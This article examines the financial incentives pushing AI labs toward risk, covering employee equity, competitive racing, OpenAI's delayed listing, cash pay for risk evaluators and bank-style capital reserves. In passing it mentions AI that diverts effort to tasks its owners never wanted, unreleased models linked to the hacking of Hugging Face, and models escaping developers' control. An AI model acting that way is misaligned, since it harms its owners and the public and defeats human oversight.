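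The employees' own shares would probably fall if releases stopped, which makes their warnings more credible. But the sources are anonymous, and Mills does not describe a release that executives pushed through against their advice. The models remain unreleased, which is some evidence of caution. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

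A lab can also take serious risks without releasing anything. Mills reports that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. A company that keeps a powerful model for its own research still gets much of the benefit, so the release example covers only part of the temptation to take risks.

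### Freedom to slow down

Charles Prince of Citigroup thought a bank could not stop lending while its rivals kept lending. AI developers face similar pressure, and for some of them it may be worse. Trout describes startups that lose billions of dollars a year and depend on investors who expect rapid growth. Such a company seems much more likely to fail by falling behind than by causing a rare disaster. The article also discusses a theory by Evans and Gilpatric in which firms take too little care if they mainly fear poor profits, but may take too much if they mainly fear lawsuits.

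Competition rewards some kinds of safety. Customers will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes in their work, so developers have a strong reason to reduce them. But customers will seldom pay extra for a model that is less likely to cause a disaster that harms strangers.

Within their own companies, some lab leaders have more freedom than bank chiefs had. Anthropic's founders and Mark Zuckerberg have far more votes than their shares alone would give them, so outside investors could not easily dismiss them for being cautious. Pressure from employees may be harder to resist. When OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman in November 2023, more than 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. As Trout notes, California does not enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor, so a lab that slows down alone could lose the staff it needs to catch up.

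Many people in the industry also think that someone else will build dangerous AI if they don't. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about extinction from AI, gives the example of a researcher at OpenAI. The researcher might reason that OpenAI will probably destroy the world even if they resign, that Google will do so if OpenAI closes, and that they might as well take the salary. *Making Sense of the Death Race* describes this explanation as somewhat overdone.

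A chief executive who fears death can reason in a similar way. Suppose the head of one lab believes the chance of catastrophe is 4% if that lab stays ahead and 8% if its main rival takes the lead. Carrying on then seems safer, even to someone who cares only about survival. The rival's head may believe the reverse. They can't both be right about which lab is safer, but neither has a selfish reason to stop alone.

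Pinter (2026) models a related problem in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*. Companies invest in AI that may divert some of its effort to tasks its owners never wanted. As AI diverts more effort across the economy, a loss that hits everyone becomes more likely. Investors allow for their own share of that loss but treat its probability as fixed, because one small company hardly affects it. They can therefore invest too much, and everyone would gain if they all cut investment slightly.

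When Pinter adds a second industry, the result can reverse, because more AI in one industry can raise prices in the other and draw its AI back to useful work. The companies in the model are also tiny, whereas a leading lab noticeably affects the overall danger, so its owners have more reason to hold back than Pinter's investors do. Even so, a larger stake is a poor remedy when each lab's decision depends on what the others do. An agreement to slow down together would address the problem more directly. According to Ma, Altman suggested in September 2026 that the leading companies might be close to one.

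### OpenAI's delayed listing

OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026 could be a sign that a lab can put safety before money. Altman said in September that it would be "an ill-advised moment" to list, given everything happening with safety. He said OpenAI needed to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest.

But OpenAI had been leaning toward a delay since at least June, when press reports gave a different main reason: SpaceX's shares had jumped after its recent listing and then quickly fallen back. Ma notes that markets in general were also unsettled. Both reasons may be genuine.

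A private company can train and release models as quickly as a listed one. Delaying its listing spares OpenAI the pressure of quarterly reporting to public shareholders, which may help it to be careful, but does not commit it to slowing down. Anthropic listed in November, two months after Amodei called for a slower pace, so whether a lab lists is a poor guide to how seriously its leaders take the danger.

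Altman's lack of shares is just as hard to interpret. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) summarizes an interview in which Altman said he regretted not taking equity because, oddly, its absence had destroyed trust. Asked whether he did the job for power, he said this "would be closer to true." He also said he wanted to leave a mark and have the most interesting and impactful job in the world.

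OpenAI has been among the leading labs throughout, even though its chief executive does not own much of it. If executives' shares were the main reason labs take risks, OpenAI would probably have been noticeably slower than its competitors. But one example is not enough to show that executives' shares make no difference, especially when OpenAI's staff and investors own so many shares.

A chief executive without shares has no direct financial reason either to gamble or to be careful. Other motives then matter more, and some are reasons to move fast. For example, someone who wants the most impactful job in the world may be reluctant to let another company get ahead.

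Altman also promised that OpenAI would put its mission first after it lists, even if the share price "falls a lot." Keeping that promise would cost him very little personally. The same promise would be more convincing from a founder with $20 billion in shares, who could lose billions by keeping it.

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

A similar problem affects the employees who judge whether a model is safe. AI companies pay them partly in shares too, and those shares would probably fall if the company stopped releasing models. In the release example, an evaluator with $44 million of shares, the average at Anthropic, would give up a gain of about $590,000 by blocking the release. One proposal is to pay risk evaluators entirely in cash.

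Ryan Greenblatt, who researches how to control untrustworthy AI systems, had suggested something similar and described the best objection he knew. When evaluators own shares, a decision that might shut the company down also costs them money, so others can see that they mean it. Colleagues may also be more willing to listen to people who are paid the same way they are than to a separate group that seems to be on the other side.

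A critic replied that evaluators should simply estimate the risk and the company should then do what it had decided in advance, regardless of how much the evaluator stood to lose by giving a warning. Greenblatt agreed that this would be ideal but did not expect companies to work that well, and on balance he still favored cash.

Labs could probably afford to pay evaluators in cash instead of shares. One participant in the discussion estimated that replacing shares with cash for a thousand engineers would cost about $600 million a year, but only a small fraction of a lab's staff work on evaluations. Shares that evaluators already own would be harder to deal with, because changing how they are paid from now on would not affect those shares. Outside evaluators avoid this problem, and according to Ma, Anthropic has promised some of them permanent access like that of employees.

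Experience at banks suggests that risk officers' authority matters at least as much as their pay. Lehman's executives overruled their risk officers on the largest deals, and could have done so however the officers were paid. Paying evaluators at AI developers in cash rather than shares would make their judgment more independent, but it would not ensure that anyone acted on that judgment.

A former investment-bank trader who now researches explainable AI compares today's AI labs to trading desks before 2008. In this comparison, the labs pursue profits with little supervision, and their safety researchers are like risk managers who own shares in the business they are supposed to restrain. After the crisis, regulators gave banks' risk managers more influence and made banks hold more capital against risky positions. The former trader proposes that AI labs also hold reserves, from 1–3% of revenue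 for narrow systems with formally verified limits to 20–35% or more for powerful systems whose reasoning nobody can check.

The comparison with banks works well for pay and authority but less well for capital. A bank's capital can absorb most of its likely losses, but a reserve of this size could not cover a $10 trillion disaster, and no amount of money could undo an extinction. The reserve would therefore work mainly as a tax on risky models. Regulators would also need to measure the risk, but AI developers have no agreed way to measure how likely a model is to escape their control. Lehman, by contrast, could calculate how far it had exceeded its own risk limit.
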